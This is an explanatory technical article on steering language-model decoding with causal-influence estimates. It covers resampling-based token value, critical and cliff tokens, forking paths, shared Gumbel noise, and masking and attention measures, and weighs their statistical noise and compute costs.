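# Using causal-influence signals to steer language model decoding, and the risks of doing so

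## How a language model picks its next token, and what causal influence means here

A language model generates text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At many positions, several tokens would be suitable. For example, the solution to an arithmetic problem might continue with "So", "Then" or "Wait", and that choice can change the text that follows, sometimes including the final answer. Decoding is the procedure that uses the model's probabilities to choose each token, and steering means changing that choice without changing the model's weights. Some decoding methods steer using an estimate of causal influence, which means either how much a candidate token would change the text after it or how much its own probability depends on the text before it.

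Several related methods use causal influence to steer decoding, but they differ in almost everything else, including what they measure. There is no standard method called "causal-influence decoding". Most of these methods date from 2025 and 2026, and most of the tests used small open models of roughly one to eight billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the largest systems.

### From scores to a token

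Call the prompt and everything generated so far the prefix. Given a prefix, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, the token's logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, which the user sets. At T = 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged. A lower temperature concentrates probability on the most likely token, and a higher one spreads it more evenly across the tokens. The table shows an invented example with five tokens (a real vocabulary has tens of thousands or more).

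| Token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 1, top-k with k = 2 | T = 1, top-p with p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| So | 2.0 | 69.5% | 49.6% | 35.2% | 62.2% | 54.7% |
| Then | 1.5 | 25.6% | 30.1% | 27.4% | 37.8% | 33.2% |
| Wait | 0.5 | 3.5% | 11.1% | 16.6% | 0 | 12.2% |
| But | 0.0 | 1.3% | 6.7% | 12.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Hence | −1.0 | 0.2% | 2.5% | 7.9% | 0 | 0 |

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, so it writes "So" every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. The last two columns show truncated sampling, which discards the least probable tokens before drawing. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities. Top-p, also known as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p at 90%, "So" and "Then" fall short at 79.7% combined, so the set also includes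 "Wait". Top-p has the advantage of adjusting the size of the set to the shape of the distribution. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, that a fixed k cuts off reasonable words when the distribution is flat and can let in poor ones when it is sharp.

Greedy decoding can miss the most probable text because the most probable next token may lead to less probable continuations. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it. Suppose "So" has a probability of about 0.5 and "Then" about 0.3, but the most likely word after "So" has a probability of 0.3 and the most likely word after "Then" has 0.9. Greedy decoding chooses the pair starting with "So", which has a probability of about 0.15, and misses the pair starting with "Then", which has about 0.27. Beam search is designed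 to reduce this problem by keeping several partial texts at once, but even the most probable text may well contain a wrong answer. Temperature, top-k and top-p don't help here either, because they adjust the probabilities at one position without accounting for where each token leads.

A "causal language model" is a model that predicts each token from the tokens before it. "Causal" refers only to the direction of prediction, meaning that later tokens cannot affect earlier ones. It does not mean that anyone has measured causes and effects in the model's output, or that the model understands cause and effect in the world well.

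### Seeing a token and setting one

*Oops, Wait* (2026) compared token probabilities in correct and incorrect reasoning traces, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer, and found "wait" and "alternatively" more often in the incorrect ones. The paper interprets these words as attempts to revise reasoning that has already gone wrong. If so, the earlier mistake is a confounder, a common cause of both the "wait" and the wrong answer, and a decoder that suppressed these words would take away a chance to correct the mistake.

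We can get around a confounder by intervening, which means setting the token by hand and observing what changes. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference between observing a choice and setting it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is opens that box, so anyone who sees the expert open box 1 can infer that the prize is in it. If a player who doesn't know where the prize is picks box 1 by coin toss, the choice carries no information about the prize, and the chance of winning is 1/2. In the usual notation, P(prize | box 1) is 1 and P(prize | do(box 1)) is 1/2, where "do" marks an action set from outside. Once the player can see where the prize is, the two probabilities are equal.

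That last point matters for language models because the prefix is fully visible. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes generation as a causal model in which the network maps the prefix to a distribution and random noise, independent of the prompt, picks the token. At a fixed prefix, forcing "Wait" therefore leads to the same distribution of continuations as sampling "Wait" by chance. Pooling tokens from different prefixes, as any count over finished traces does, introduces confounding, so the reliable comparison is between candidate tokens at the same prefix.

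Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Opening*, made both kinds of comparison. In naturally sampled traces on grade-school mathematics problems, those that opened with "Okay" or "Alright" ran much longer than those that opened with "To" or "First". The difference remained when the researchers forced each opening on every question, so which questions attract which opening could not fully explain it. They then took existing traces, changed only the first token, kept the next 199 tokens and let the model continue. For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, replacing a long-trace opening with "To" cut the remaining reasoning from 1,461 tokens to 419 on average, while accuracy fell from 88.6% to 86.3%. Because the text in between was fixed, this experiment separates the opening word's direct effect on positions hundreds of tokens later from its effect through the text that it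 brings about.

The experiment has limits. The model would seldom write the edited prefixes by itself, since the 199 tokens were generated after a different opening. All three models came from the same family, trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The effect was also far weaker on programming problems, where the same kind of swap shortened the rest of the reasoning by only 5 to 13%.

A language model treats a forced token like any other text, as evidence about what sort of document it is in. *A Tale of Two Structures* (2025) gives the example of a world in which 75% of conversations are about the weather and the rest are fairy tales. "It is a sunny day" is three times as common in fairy tales, so it is equally likely to have come from either. A model that predicts from records of these conversations will follow that sentence with weather half the time. If some outside force had made every conversation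 open with the sentence, it would be no evidence about the topic, and weather should follow 75% of the time. An ordinary language model still continues with weather half the time when a person has inserted the sentence. Interventions on tokens therefore measure what a token does to the model's output, not what the same act would do in the world the text describes.

A counterfactual requires replaying the sampler's random noise, which an intervention does not. In an example from Chatzi and colleagues, a model has answered that its favourite color is blue, the color of the sea. Replacing "blue" with "purple" and generating the rest with new noise is an intervention, and the rest of the reply may take any form. To find what the same reply would have been with "purple" in it, their method reuses the stored noise from the original reply. At each step, it chooses the token with the highest sum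 of log-probability and stored noise. In their illustration, the reply becomes purple, the color of lavender. Most steering methods need only the intervention.

### What can depend on what

"Dependency between candidate tokens" can refer to three different relations, but candidates for the same position cannot cause each other. If the model writes "So" at a position, "Wait" never occurs there, and vice versa. Their probabilities are linked because softmax makes the probabilities of all candidates sum to one, but this normalization is not causal influence between the tokens.

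What one can compare is their downstream effects: how much choosing each candidate changes the later text or the final answer. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, define the value v(x, t) of candidate t at prefix x as the probability of a correct final answer if generation continues from there. They then subtract the average over all plausible candidates at that prefix:

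Δv(x, t) = v(x, t) − mean of v(x, t′) over the plausible candidates t′

The subtraction removes the effect of the problem's difficulty, which would otherwise outweigh everything else. A token counts as plausible if the model gives it a probability of at least 1%, so all five tokens in the table above would pass at T = 1. In the researchers' main dataset, the best and worst candidates at a prefix differed by 7.3 percentage points on average. They picked problems that the model solved in two to six out of eight tries, and positions among the 5% where its probabilities were most spread out, so the figure doesn't describe the average token. Some of the gap is also noise, because they estimated each value from 128 sampled continuations, which gives a standard error of about 4 points when the success rate is near one half.

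Upstream dependence is how much a candidate's probability depends on earlier text. To measure it, one changes part of that text, holds the rest fixed and compares the two next-token distributions. Liu and colleagues did this for the opening word, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions and is zero when they are identical. The most sensitive tenth of positions accounted for about 69 to 82% of the total divergence, and at most other positions the opening word made little difference. A decoder that acts on such a measure could therefore leave most tokens unchanged.

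Candidates can depend directly on each other only if they are for different positions that are still empty. A left-to-right model never has two such positions to fill at once, but a diffusion language model starts from a row of masked positions and fills in several per step. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (Kawamura, Kawaguchi and Liu, 2026) uses the example of a prompt whose answer is either "Harry Potter" or "Star Wars". If both are equally likely, the correct probabilities are half "Harry" and half "Star" for the first position, and half "Potter" and half "Wars" for the second. But a decoder that draws the two words independently will write "Harry Wars" or "Star Potter" half the time. Better estimates for each position can't fix this, because the error comes from treating the positions as independent. Some recent methods therefore estimate the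 dependencies between positions before filling them. *DAPD* (2026) treats the masked positions as a graph and fills together only those without a direct link, while *Dependency-Guided Parallel Decoding in Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2026) predicts the dependencies in a single pass through the network.

### Where these methods sit among decoding methods

The survey by Wang and colleagues sorts recent decoding work into contrastive, guided and parallel decoding, and these categories match the three relations fairly well. Contrastive decoding computes two sets of logits and favours tokens that score higher in one than in the other. For example, context-aware decoding runs the model with and without a supporting document and boosts the tokens that the document made more likely, so it rewards upstream dependence. Guided decoding adjusts the model's distribution with an outside score.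 It includes methods that estimate downstream effects, such as Jailbreak Value Decoding, which estimates how likely harmful text is to appear after a given point.

Parallel decoding is a looser fit, because in the survey it mostly means drafting several tokens quickly and then having the full model check them. The goal there is speed, whereas the diffusion methods have to make sure the tokens fit together at all. The survey also reports that contrastive methods depend heavily on a good choice of what to contrast, and that search guided by a learned value function has worked on trees 64 steps deep but takes too much compute on larger ones.

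### What "consistent" can mean

Developers of these methods often promise more consistent reasoning, but "consistent" has no settled meaning. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research from 2019 to 2025 and found definitions that covered different behaviours and sometimes contradicted each other. Three senses of the word matter for decoding.

*Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (Wang, Wang and Nie, 2025) describes self-consistency as generating several reasoning paths for one question and choosing the most frequent final answer. Some studies of model explanations use the same term to mean how stable an explanation is when the input varies slightly.

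A reasoning trace is consistent in one sense if its later steps follow from earlier ones. Some beam searches aim for this by checking each step before extending it, as Deductive Beam Search does with a verifier that tests whether the step follows. Contrastive methods that increase the context's influence aim for it less directly, and diffusion methods aim for a very local version, the compatibility of neighbouring words. A trace that is consistent in this sense can still start from a false premise.

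Answers can also stay the same when a question is reworded. Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, measure this by paraphrasing a question k times, decoding each version greedily and taking the share of replies that match the most common one. Greedy decoding removes sampling noise, so any disagreement comes from the wording. Few decoding methods aim for this kind of stability, though one variant of self-consistency votes across paraphrases of the question. This stability doesn't guarantee truth either. Flouro and Chadwick, who work at a company that develops model compression, asked a very small model for the largest planet in ten phrasings and got varied answers, including the correct one, Jupiter. After compression, the model answered more consistently, but its most common answer, given for six of the ten phrasings, was the sun.

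Methods that steer by candidate value are meant to produce a correct final answer, not to achieve any of the three goals. They can make a correct answer more likely even if the samples still disagree or the written steps contain gaps.

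## Measuring a token's influence by resampling what follows

The most direct way to measure a candidate token's downstream effect is to force the token and sample what follows. A researcher fixes the prefix, appends one candidate and uses ordinary sampling to generate K continuations, called rollouts, that each end in a final answer. Repeating this for every plausible candidate gives one set of answers per candidate. Because the prefix is the same each time, any difference between the sets comes from the forced token or from sampling chance.

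When the researcher knows the correct answer, the share of correct rollouts is an estimate of candidate value:

v̂(x, t) = (correct rollouts after t) / K

Subtracting the average over the candidates at that prefix gives the relative candidate value. Without an answer key, one can still measure how far a token shifts the answers. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, use the total variation distance:

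TVD(p, q) = ½ Σ_k |p_k − q_k|

Here p_k and q_k are the shares of answer k in two sets of rollouts. The distance is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two sets have no answer in common. In the invented example below, the correct answer is 12.

| Forced token | Answer 12 | Answer 15 | Answer 9 | Value | Relative value | Distance from "So" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| So | 60% | 30% | 10% | 60% | −5 points | 0 |
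| Then | 60% | 10% | 30% | 60% | −5 points | 0.20 |
| Wait | 75% | 15% | 10% | 75% | +10 points | 0.15 |

"So" and "Then" have the same value but lead to different wrong answers, and only the distance between their answer distributions shows this difference. Two tokens' values never differ by more than this distance, so tokens with different values always have different answer distributions. But the distance has no direction, so a decoder can't use it to tell which of two tokens is better. Neither measure detects a change in the reasoning that leaves the final answer the same.

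Both measures also depend on how the researcher produces the rollouts. Ordinary sampling picks all the later tokens, so a candidate's value could differ under a decoder that steers those tokens too. The length limit also matters. Yang and colleagues stopped rollouts at 32,000 tokens and counted any without a readable final answer as wrong. With a tight limit, a token that merely makes the reasoning longer would look harmful.

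Many studies follow one finished trace and estimate the chance of success after each of its tokens, instead of comparing alternatives at one position. The two kinds of measurement are connected. The value of a prefix is the average of its candidates' values, weighted by their probabilities:

v(x) = Σ_t p(t | x) · v(x, t)

So a token that the model was almost certain to write can hardly change the value. If its probability is 99%, writing it can lower the chance of success by at most one percentage point, because nearly all the rollouts from the earlier prefix already contained it.

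### Tokens after which solutions fail

In *Critical Tokens Matter*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) applied this kind of resampling to incorrect solutions of math problems, sampling 64 rollouts after every token. They defined the "critical token" as the first one after which no rollout reached the correct answer and the success rate stayed below 5% for the rest of the solution. In their main example, the critical token was "owed", and replacing it with "paid" made a correct answer much more likely.

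The researchers found a critical token in all 100 of the solutions they took from MATH, a set of competition problems, and in 99 of 100 from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. High counts are to be expected, because a solution that ends in a wrong answer must lose its last chance of being right somewhere. Zero successes in 64 tries is also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 4.6%. The more informative result came from banning the critical token and making the model write something else in its place. About 30% of single rollouts were then correct, and over 90% of the problems had at least one correct answer among 64 rollouts.

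In 65% of the GSM8K solutions and 87% of the MATH solutions, the critical token was not the one that human annotators had marked as the error. In 56 of the 87 mismatched MATH solutions, the critical token came before the error, which suggests that the wording had already made a wrong answer almost certain. In the other 31, it came after the error, so the model could still have recovered for a while after making the mistake. A decoder that intervened at visible mistakes would therefore often do so in the wrong place.

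Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning*, looked for indispensable tokens in correct solutions. They replaced each token with the model's second and third choices in turn, continued greedily, and marked the original as critical if both replacements led to wrong answers. This needs one or two rollouts per token instead of 64, and it usually marked fewer than 12% of the tokens. However, a greedy rollout follows only one path, so it doesn't measure how likely success is. The formula also sets no minimum probability for the replacements. Where the model is nearly certain, its second choice may be a token it would almost never write, and a failure after such a token is weak evidence about ordinary decoding.

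A critical token in Lin and colleagues' sense marks the point where the chance of success has run out, which may be well after it fell. If the success rate drops from 70% to 10% at one token and reaches zero twenty tokens later, the critical token is the later one. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, look for the drop. They call a token a cliff token if the estimated success rate falls by more than a fixed margin plus an allowance for noise:

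v̂(before) − v̂(after) > 0.1 + 1.645 · SE

SE is the standard error of the difference, which measures how much the difference would vary between sets of rollouts. With 64 rollouts per position, the drop must exceed 18 to 24 percentage points, depending on the success rates.

Ko and colleagues examined 1,610 traces from seven models with up to 8 billion parameters and found 709 cliff tokens in 358 of the traces. Nearly a third of those traces still reached the correct answer. In one of them, the success rate fell from 69% to 34% at one token and later from 44% to 16% at another, though neither token was the model's arithmetic mistake. The rate then rose to 80% after the model wrote "But wait" and corrected the mistake.

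To test whether cliff tokens cause failures, the researchers sampled new rollouts from incorrect traces, starting just before and just after the first cliff token in each. For Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school problems, 60% of the rollouts started before the token were correct, compared with 23% of those started after it. The comparison used 21 traces, but the 37-point gap is large, with a confidence interval of 23 to 50 points.

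For other models, the drops shrank when measured again. A token counted as a cliff token only if its apparent drop was at least 18 points. On MATH500, a subset of the competition problems, the new rollouts gave average drops of 20 to 32 points for the three Llama models but only 9 to 15 for the three Qwen models and Gemma. Shrinkage is expected after searching long traces for the largest drops, because the search also picks up positions where the estimated success rate was too high before the token or too low after it. At a success rate near one half, about one in 300 tokens with no effect would pass the test, and many traces are longer than 300 tokens.

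Cliffs at tokens to which the model gave a probability above 99%, which Ko and colleagues call "deterministic", are almost certainly noise. They make up 48% of the cliffs for Qwen3-8B, 45% for Gemma-3-4B and 9% for Llama-3.2-1B. By the averaging formula above, such a token can lower the success rate by at most one point, so a real drop of 18 points is impossible. Unless the rollouts before and after the token differed in some other way, these cliffs are sampling errors. Ko and colleagues also found that training a model to avoid deterministic cliffs helped less than training it to avoid the others. They attribute this to the difficulty of shifting a near-certain prediction, but we would also expect this result if those tokens did no harm.

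The remaining cliffs are more relevant to decoding. In the Llama models, 53 to 62% of cliff tokens were less probable choices that the sampler drew at an uncertain position, and greedy decoding would have avoided them. But across all seven models, 25 to 42% of cliff tokens were the most probable token at an uncertain position, so greedy decoding would have chosen them too.

### Forks and the noise around them

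*Forking paths* studies also measure a token's influence by resampling, but without needing the correct answer. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) defines a forking token as one that, when it replaces the token on the original path, changes the distribution of final answers by at least a set threshold. Plotting the answer distribution at every position gives a curve for the whole trace, in which forks appear as sudden jumps.

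With few rollouts, though, the curve jumps everywhere. To find out how many of the jumps were real, Bigelow and colleagues generated almost 1.8 billion tokens for 100 multiple-choice questions, using two 8-billion-parameter models. With hundreds of rollouts per position, the curves became smooth apart from a few sharp forks. Most tokens hardly affected the answer, and most of the jumps seen with fewer rollouts were sampling noise. The noise shrank with the square root of the number of rollouts, as expected for independent samples, so halving it takes four times as many rollouts.

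Noise also inflates the measured distance, because distances can't be negative and so random errors don't cancel out. Even with 200 rollouts per position, repeated runs at the same position differed by about 0.045 on average, so a measured distance of that size isn't evidence that the token had any effect.

Since the true curve is mostly flat, data can be pooled across neighbouring positions. Bigelow and colleagues detect likely forks statistically and then average the answer counts between them. When they sampled every fourth token with 30 rollouts each, this was as accurate as using 3.3 times as many rollouts without averaging. The saving comes mainly from stretches where the distribution barely changes. At the largest forks, where the distribution shifted by 0.20 or more, the smoothed estimates were slightly worse than the raw ones, and a decoder would most need accurate estimates there.

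### How much of the gap between candidates is real

The average gap of 7.3 points between the best and worst candidates at a prefix comes from the Reasoning Candidate-Token Value (RCTV) dataset. Yang and colleagues built the main part of it with 500 mathematics problems and a small reasoning model, Qwen3-1.7B. For each problem, they took one trace and chose one uncertain position in it, excluding the first and last 100 tokens of the reasoning. The 500 prefixes had 2,715 plausible candidates, about five each, with 128 rollouts per candidate and 347,520 in total.

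At a tenth of the prefixes, the gap was larger than 14.1 points. To see how much of these gaps could be noise, take a single candidate first. If its true value is v, the standard error of the estimate is

SE = √(v(1 − v) / K)

which is 4.4 points for v = 0.5 and K = 128. Taking the highest and lowest of several estimates makes matters worse, because the highest is likely to be one that came out too high and the lowest one that came out too low. For five equally good candidates, the expected gap is about 2.33 standard errors. The table shows what noise alone would produce.

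| True value of all five candidates | Standard error, 128 rollouts | Expected gap, 128 rollouts | Expected gap, 512 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.4 points | 10.3 points | 5.1 points |
| 80% or 20% | 3.5 points | 8.2 points | 4.1 points |
| 90% or 10% | 2.7 points | 6.2 points | 3.1 points |
| 95% or 5% | 1.9 points | 4.5 points | 2.2 points |

If every prefix had a success rate of one half, noise alone would produce a larger average gap than the 7.3 points Yang and colleagues measured. Many of their prefixes must therefore have had success rates well above or below one half, where the noise is smaller. Even so, noise could account for a large part of the average gap.

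Sampling noise can't account for all of the variation in the estimates. Yang and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations in which all candidates at a prefix had the same true value, and in every one the estimates varied less than in the real data. This is strong evidence that some candidates are better than others, but it doesn't show how much better, and the researchers don't report a gap corrected for noise.

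They also calculated how confident one can be about the order of any two candidates. Of the 5,515 pairs with different estimates, only 26% reached 90% confidence. These included all 729 pairs with a measured gap of at least 8 points, but those 729 came from only 199 of the 500 prefixes. Even these confidence levels may be too high, because the calculation assumes that each candidate's value could be almost anything, regardless of the others at the same prefix. But two near-synonyms are much more likely to be one point apart than forty. If most true differences are small, the largest measured gaps are partly due to luck.

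A simple fix would be to split the rollouts into two halves, using one to pick the best and worst candidates and the other to measure the gap between them. The second half played no part in the selection, so its errors would be as likely to shrink the gap as to widen it. Ko and colleagues used the same principle when they ran new rollouts at cliff tokens, and the correction was substantial.

### Holding the sampling noise fixed

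So far, each candidate's rollouts have used their own random draws. One candidate may simply get luckier draws than another, and an obvious remedy is to give both the same ones. The counterfactual method of Chatzi and colleagues makes this possible, because it replays a reply with its original noise after one token changes. Its rule for choosing the token at step i is known as the Gumbel-max trick:

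chosen token = argmax_t [log p_i(t) + u_i(t)]

Each u_i(t) is an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. With this noise, each token is chosen with exactly its softmax probability, so the result is ordinary sampling with the randomness separated out. Storing the noise for the whole vocabulary at every step would take a lot of memory, so the method saves the state of the random number generator and regenerates the noise from it. If that state wasn't saved, the method in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) can infer noise that could have produced the finished text.

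The replay tends to stay close to the original. Suppose the model gave token A a probability of 60% and token B 40%, and the sampler drew A. If the change raises A to 70%, the replay is certain to pick A again. If it lowers A to 50%, the replay still picks A with a probability of 0.5/0.6, or 83%. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that a replay always makes the original token more likely than its new probability alone would. The similarity between a reply and its counterfactual is therefore partly a product of the method. It also depends on the choice of sampler, since other samplers with the same token probabilities would give different counterfactuals, and the text alone can't show which is right. Limiting the candidates with top-k or top-p removes the guarantee that the replay will pick the original token again if it has become relatively more likely.

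The same noise can make comparisons more precise. Let R_a and R_b be 1 if a rollout after candidate a or b is correct and 0 if it isn't. The variance of their difference follows a simple rule:

Var(R_a − R_b), separate noise = Var(R_a − R_b), shared noise + 2 · Cov(R_a, R_b), shared noise

If shared noise makes both rollouts succeed or fail together, their covariance is positive, which makes the comparison more precise without changing the average difference. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) proved this for comparisons between whole models in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*. In their experiments, shared noise reduced the number of samples needed by up to 75% when the models were similar, and by almost nothing when they were very different.

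The same mathematics applies to two candidate tokens, but the benefit may not be as large. If both candidates have a value of one half and each gets 128 independent rollouts, the estimated difference between them has a standard error of 6.25 percentage points. A correlation of 0.75 between their outcomes would halve it. But the noise is assigned by position in the text, so if one continuation contains an extra word, every later word gets noise that the other continuation used for a different word. Over thousands of tokens, the two continuations could easily diverge. Shared noise should therefore help most with short continuations and near-synonyms. Yang and colleagues sampled each candidate's rollouts independently, so their RCTV results don't show how much shared noise would help.

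Sharing noise also changes the estimate of how often the other token would have succeeded where the chosen one failed. For example, two candidate tokens might each lead directly to a one-word answer, which is right 48% of the time for one and 50% for the other. With separate noise, the weaker candidate succeeds where the stronger one fails in 24% of paired rollouts. With shared Gumbel noise, this never happens. Claims about individual solutions therefore depend on the assumed noise, even though each candidate's average success rate is the same in both cases.

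### What full resampling costs

Resampling at every position of a trace with T tokens, with N rollouts each, produces about N·T²/2 tokens, because each rollout has to finish the text. A trace of 1,000 tokens with 64 rollouts per position requires about 32 million tokens. Ko and colleagues used 4,047 GPU-hours for their 1,610 traces, or about 2.5 GPU-hours per trace. Traces for the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, took about 7.5 GPU-hours each. Checking only every fourth token would have used less compute, but it found just 41% of the cliff tokens, though some of the missed ones may have been noise.

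A decoder would have an even harder time, because it has to compare several candidates before writing each token. The main part of RCTV took an estimated 2,755 GPU-hours, including problem selection, or about 5.5 GPU-hours per position. A decoder that made the same comparison at only the most uncertain 5% of positions in an 8,000-token trace would need roughly 2,200 GPU-hours to answer one question.

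The decoder would also need the correct answer, which the user is trying to find. A program that checks answers could replace the answer key, but then the decoder could return the first rollout that passes. Even without a checker, comparing five candidate tokens with 128 rollouts each produces 640 complete solutions, and the decoder could return their most common answer instead of choosing a token.

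Full resampling is more useful as a reference for testing estimates that need less compute. Yang and colleagues used RCTV this way to test whether a model's internal activations predict which candidates will do better. Resampling gives noisy measurements, so even a perfect predictor of the true values would sometimes disagree with the measured ones.

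## Cheaper estimates from masking, attention and internal activations

Several alternatives to resampling use less compute and work with existing text. Some hide part of the text and measure how the model's probabilities change. Others read the network's activations, the numbers it computes at each position before producing next-token probabilities. Most of these measurements take one pass through the network, but they are reliable enough for decoding only if they agree reasonably well with resampling.

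### Hiding a sentence from later text

In a standard language model, attention heads carry information from earlier to later text. At each position, a head gives every token so far a weight and mixes in information from each token in proportion to its weight. The weights add up to one. To mask a sentence, a researcher sets the weights that all later tokens give it to zero. The text stays the same, but the network can no longer use that sentence.

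At each later position there are now two next-token distributions: p with the sentence visible and q with it hidden. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart they are:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i)

The KL divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. Suppose hiding a sentence changes the probabilities of "So", "Then" and "Wait" from 60%, 30% and 10% to 40%, 30% and 30%. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.6 · log(60/40) + 0.3 · log(30/30) + 0.1 · log(10/30), or about 0.13. Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.17, so the order matters.

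In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used masking to estimate how strongly each sentence of a reasoning trace depends on each earlier one. They hid one sentence at a time, took the logarithm of the KL divergence at every later token and averaged it over each later sentence. Hiding a sentence takes one pass over the rest of the trace, which the network can process in parallel because the tokens are already written. For comparison, the researchers resampled from each sentence 100 times.

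They tested this on 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten competition problems. In the resampling version, they measured how much less often a given later sentence, or a close paraphrase of it, appeared in rollouts where a sentence with a different meaning had replaced the original. They then compared the two sets of scores using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures rank all sentence pairs in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

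The correlation between the two measures averaged 0.20 and was positive in 19 of the 20 traces. At that level, one ranking accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the other. For sentences fewer than five apart, the correlation rose to 0.34, which accounts for about 12%.

Masking and resampling should disagree somewhat, because masking measures only direct effects. Suppose that sentence A leads the model to write B, and B leads it to write C. Hiding A while B stays visible may not change C. Resampling replaces A and everything after it, so it also captures A's indirect effect through B. The higher correlation at short range fits this explanation, since there is less text in between to carry indirect effects. Sampling noise in the rollouts also lowers the correlation, and Bogdan and colleagues consider the agreement substantial for these reasons. But a decoder needs the total effect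 of a choice, and a correlation of 0.20 is too low for masking to replace resampling.

Masking also puts the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, where text is present but no later token can draw on it. Some of the change in probabilities may come from this unusual state and not from the missing information. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which is one reason they checked masking against resampling. Another weakness is that KL divergence doesn't distinguish a change in wording, such as "So" to "Thus", from a change in content, such as 12 to 15.

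Even perfect masking would measure only how much each candidate depends on earlier text. Hiding an earlier sentence shows which candidates become less likely without it. Steering also requires an estimate of how each candidate would affect later text, which masking can't provide because that text doesn't exist yet. The approach suits diffusion models better, where a matrix of dependencies can help decide which positions to fill together.

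### Using the attention weights themselves

Using attention weights takes even less computation, because the network calculates them anyway. Bogdan and colleagues averaged them over the tokens in each pair of sentences, then calculated how much attention each sentence received from sentences at least four places later. Most heads spread their attention widely, but some, which the researchers called "receiver heads", concentrated it on a few sentences. They used the weights of these heads to score sentences. Planning, expressions of doubt and self-checking scored highest, while calculations scored low.

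These scores had a rank correlation of 0.22 with each sentence's average effect on later sentences measured by resampling, and 0.19 with the effect measured by masking. Attention correlated with resampling about as well as masking did, and it required no extra passes.

A high attention weight doesn't show that a sentence had an effect, because later layers may not use the attention head's output. For example, self-checking sentences were among the most attended, yet replacing them had little effect on the final answer. Position also distorts the scores. Early sentences share attention with fewer others, while late sentences are closer to the text that follows them, and there is no reason to expect these effects to cancel out.

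The researchers tested whether the receiver heads matter by switching them off. Accuracy fell from 64% to 28% without the 512 heads whose attention was most concentrated, out of 1,920 in the model, and to 37% without a similar set of other heads in the same layers. With 256 heads switched off, the difference was not clear (49% for receiver heads and 53% for the others). The receiver heads therefore seem somewhat more important than average, but this experiment doesn't test whether the sentences they concentrate on are important.

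### Comparing measured dependencies with the written argument

Reading the trace may not be a reliable way to check these estimates, even though a reader can often see which step follows from which. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) report that step-to-step dependencies of the kind measured in *Thought Anchors* do not match the relations in the text, such as where one step derives from, verifies or contradicts an earlier one. They developed a way to mark these relations, annotated 31 traces by hand, and then used language models to annotate 1,260 traces from five models.

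The measurements may be poor, for the reasons above, or the model may not rely on the sentences that a reader would take as premises. It might, for instance, recompute a result from the original question. We can't tell from the mismatch alone which explanation is right. Annotation errors could also contribute, because although the human annotators agreed closely with each other, the automatic annotation of relations was less accurate, with an F1 score of 0.65 against the human version (1 would be perfect).

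Masking can link the same sentences in a trace that a reader would. In one *Thought Anchors* example, a model has to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first proposes 20, then gets 19 by a different method, points out the discrepancy and resolves it by excluding leading zeros. Masking links the sentence that first casts doubt on 20 to the later ones that state and resolve the discrepancy. But this is a single case study, and the finding from Lee and colleagues suggests that such a close match isn't typical, so a decoder shouldn't treat the visible logic of a trace as a substitute for measured dependence.

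### Measuring the change in the answer's probability

The estimates so far concern later sentences, but a decoder is usually more interested in the final answer. Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Credit*, measure how much a piece of reasoning supports the answer. They take a finished solution, consisting of a question x, reasoning r and an answer a, and find up to ten spans such as calculations and sentences. They replace each span with padding tokens, which normally just fill unused space, and calculate its importance:

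I(s) = log P(a | x, r) − log P(a | x, r without s)

The network can compute both log-probabilities without generating new text, so each span needs only one extra forward pass, or five to seven per solution on average.

Khandoga and colleagues designed the method for training. Reinforcement learning often gives every token in a successful solution the same credit, and they used the importance scores to give some tokens more. On grade-school problems, this raised the accuracy of three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters by 0.8 to 1.1 percentage points compared with equal credit. Giving the least important spans the most credit lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 1.8 points. These results suggest, indirectly, that the scores contain some useful information. However, each setting had only three training runs, and the final gain was statistically significant for just one of the three models. The method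 did not help on programming problems.

Chained calculations were 11 times as common in the highest-scoring spans as in low-scoring ones. Bogdan and colleagues found planning and doubt more important than calculation, but they used resampling, which measures a different effect. If we hide "6 + 3 + 1 = 10", the answer loses a calculation it depends on. If we remove the line and let the model continue, it will probably redo the sum. Steering also lets the model continue, so resampling is more relevant to decoding.

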